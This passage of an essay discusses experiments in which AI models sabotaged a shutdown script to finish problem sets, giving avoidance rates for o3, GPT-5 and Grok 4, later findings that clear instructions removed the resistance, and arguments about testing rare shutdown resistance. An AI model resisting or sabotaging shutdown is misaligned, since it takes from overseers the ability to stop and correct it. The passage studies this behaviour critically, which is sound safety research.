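Such tests can be informative, as in the experiment where models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of problems. Thorstad gives Schlatter and colleagues' results for 13 models, of which the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. With an instruction in the prompt to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger instruction, which gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%.

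Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the remaining resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers said they would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. An agent with a strong survival goal should, if anything, have resisted more in that case.

Bostrom's argument would lead us to expect the first result from an agent that wants to finish its task. The later results suggest that these models gave more weight to clear instructions than to finishing. Thorstad compares this with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers to eat it only until its owner gives the command. A request to shut down can likewise change what an agent prefers, or give it evidence that continuing would do harm.

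These models date from 2025, and the test covered one task, which Thorstad notes involved no significant harm, let alone a catastrophe. Developers can't safely reproduce the situations that worry them most, so forecasts about those situations still depend on behavior carrying over from milder ones.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. An agent that resists shutdown in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. Developers also often change a model after testing it, so *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) studies how fragile an agent's acceptance of shutdown is. If a small change to the agent or its surroundings could make it start resisting, developers would have to repeat their tests after every update.
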